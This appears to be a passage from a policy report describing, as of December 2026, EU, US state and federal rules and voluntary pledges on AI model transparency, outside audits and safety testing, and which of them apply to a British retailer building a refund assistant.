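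Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that think their model provider has not told them enough. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found officials very cooperative before August.

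The AI Office may be too small for this work. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38 people. Huawei's centre in Banbury had about as many people examining Huawei's products alone, and they could not finish. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The attack came a few weeks before the Office could impose fines, so the next serious incident will be a better test of whether companies tell the Office first.

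### California, New York and Illinois

No American state makes AI developers publish a model's architecture. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly covers safety practices. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

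A company could truthfully report that no outsider took part. It may also redact trade secrets, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar explanation for its readers. Companies give the state some information in confidence, including summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

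New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety plan. They must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it does not require an outside audit.

Illinois does. Its Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, obliges frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results, and what they publish. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this law along with measures in California and Virginia that deal with the auditors themselves. (The Coalition campaigns for such laws and offered input on the Illinois bill.)

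California passed two bills on outside AI auditors, which American lawmakers call independent verification organisations. Under the first, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for these auditors. The second creates a register and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has only told a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

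A register should make it easier to exclude an auditor who has lied, but the threat of removal did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Checking an auditor's competence may be even harder. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A licensing body could more easily ask whether an auditor had invested in the company or helped design the safeguards under review.

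### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, federally licensed organisations would audit frontier developers, and a centre in the Commerce Department would analyse the reports (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). A section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development could displace rules like those in California and Illinois.

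Under the draft, an auditor would check whether a developer has complied with the law and judge whether its precautions are adequate. The draft defines adequate precautions as those sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's future benefits against such a risk, so two licensed auditors could easily reach different answers, as METR and Anthropic did about the evidence on automated research. The developer would then have a reason to hire the more lenient auditor.

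Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could not send them away.

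### Federal testing under unpublished rules

Until Congress acts, federal review is voluntary. In May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the companies may supply models with reduced safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do. According to Newsday (2026), a June executive order lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

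The administration did not publish the framework for these reviews. On 9 September a coalition of groups from left and right wrote to President Trump asking him to release it. The letter, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. There are good reasons to keep the results of a weapons test secret, but fewer to keep the procedure secret. If the procedure is secret, the public cannot know whether a company that says it took part allowed a month of testing or a day.

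### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
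2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The third layer commits companies to outside review, and the fourth lets the reviewer report to someone who does not run the product. But the accord names only the board as a recipient of the auditor's findings, so a company could keep its promise without sharing them with customers or regulators. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

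Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its pledge by hiring a firm that helped design its safeguards and letting it examine only a few of them, and so could a company that gave a rigorous reviewer access to everything. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships beforehand and have someone else review their work.

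The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain if accreditation became the norm. Under accreditation, clients would still hire their own auditors.

The signatories may fill some of these gaps themselves, as they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later laws and that Amodei stressed it was only "a start".

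### How voluntary testing can lapse

A few weeks before the signing, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, which showed how easily a company can leave a voluntary arrangement. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The report gives no reason for Anthropic's decision, and a company that takes part voluntarily does not have to give one.

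On the same day, Anthropic said it would give METR "wide-ranging access". It was still open to outside review, but it chose which outsider to admit. METR's study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research does not replace the Institute's hacking tests. The Institute later tested Mythos 5.1, but too late to affect the release.

The new laws might not have prevented this. Because Anthropic signed the EU's Code, it must use an outside evaluator or justify not doing so, but it does not have to choose the British institute. California requires it only to disclose how far outsiders were involved. The annual audit in Illinois could fall months before or after a given release. Of the proposals described here, Schiff's bill would do the most to stop a company from releasing a model without prior outside approval.

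### Which duties reach Larkfield

The table lists the main rules and pledges as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Content | Force and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model | Short description of architecture; size; training details for officials only | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
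| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (as the Code applies it) | AI Office | Unredacted report, test results, outside evaluators' reports | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users | Notice that they are dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on generated content | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Public; state in confidence | Safety plan and model reports; incidents and internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
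| New York, RAISE Act | Public; state | Safety plan; incidents | From January 2027; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Outside auditor; public in part | Annual audit; safety plan and model reports | Binding state law |
| Bills in Congress | Federal regulator | Evaluations; under one bill, approval before release | Not law |
| White House accord | Outside auditor; board committee | Whether the company's controls work | Voluntary; no sanction |

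Most of these rules do not apply to Larkfield. It has never trained a model, so the state laws on frontier developers do not cover it. Under the EU's rules, it would count as a model provider only if it substantially modified a model, and then only for the modification. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a retailer would use.

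Article 50 applies to Larkfield, even though it is a British company, if it offers the assistant to customers in the EU. Larkfield must make clear to those customers that they are talking to an AI. Generated text must also carry a machine-readable mark, which Larkfield would probably depend on its model provider to add. The grace period for marking on older systems ended on 2 December 2026. National authorities will do much of the enforcement against companies that use AI, but by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office to contact.

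Larkfield would face much heavier duties if it used AI to sift job applications, a use the Act classes as high-risk. It might then have to keep documentation on the whole system, including how its parts fit together. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Nothing in the table requires Larkfield to show an outsider its refund tool's code or the results of its 500 test complaints. The rules listed there give it more rights than duties. If it builds the refund assistant for customers in the EU, it can ask the model's provider what the model cannot do, and complain to the AI Office if the answer is inadequate.
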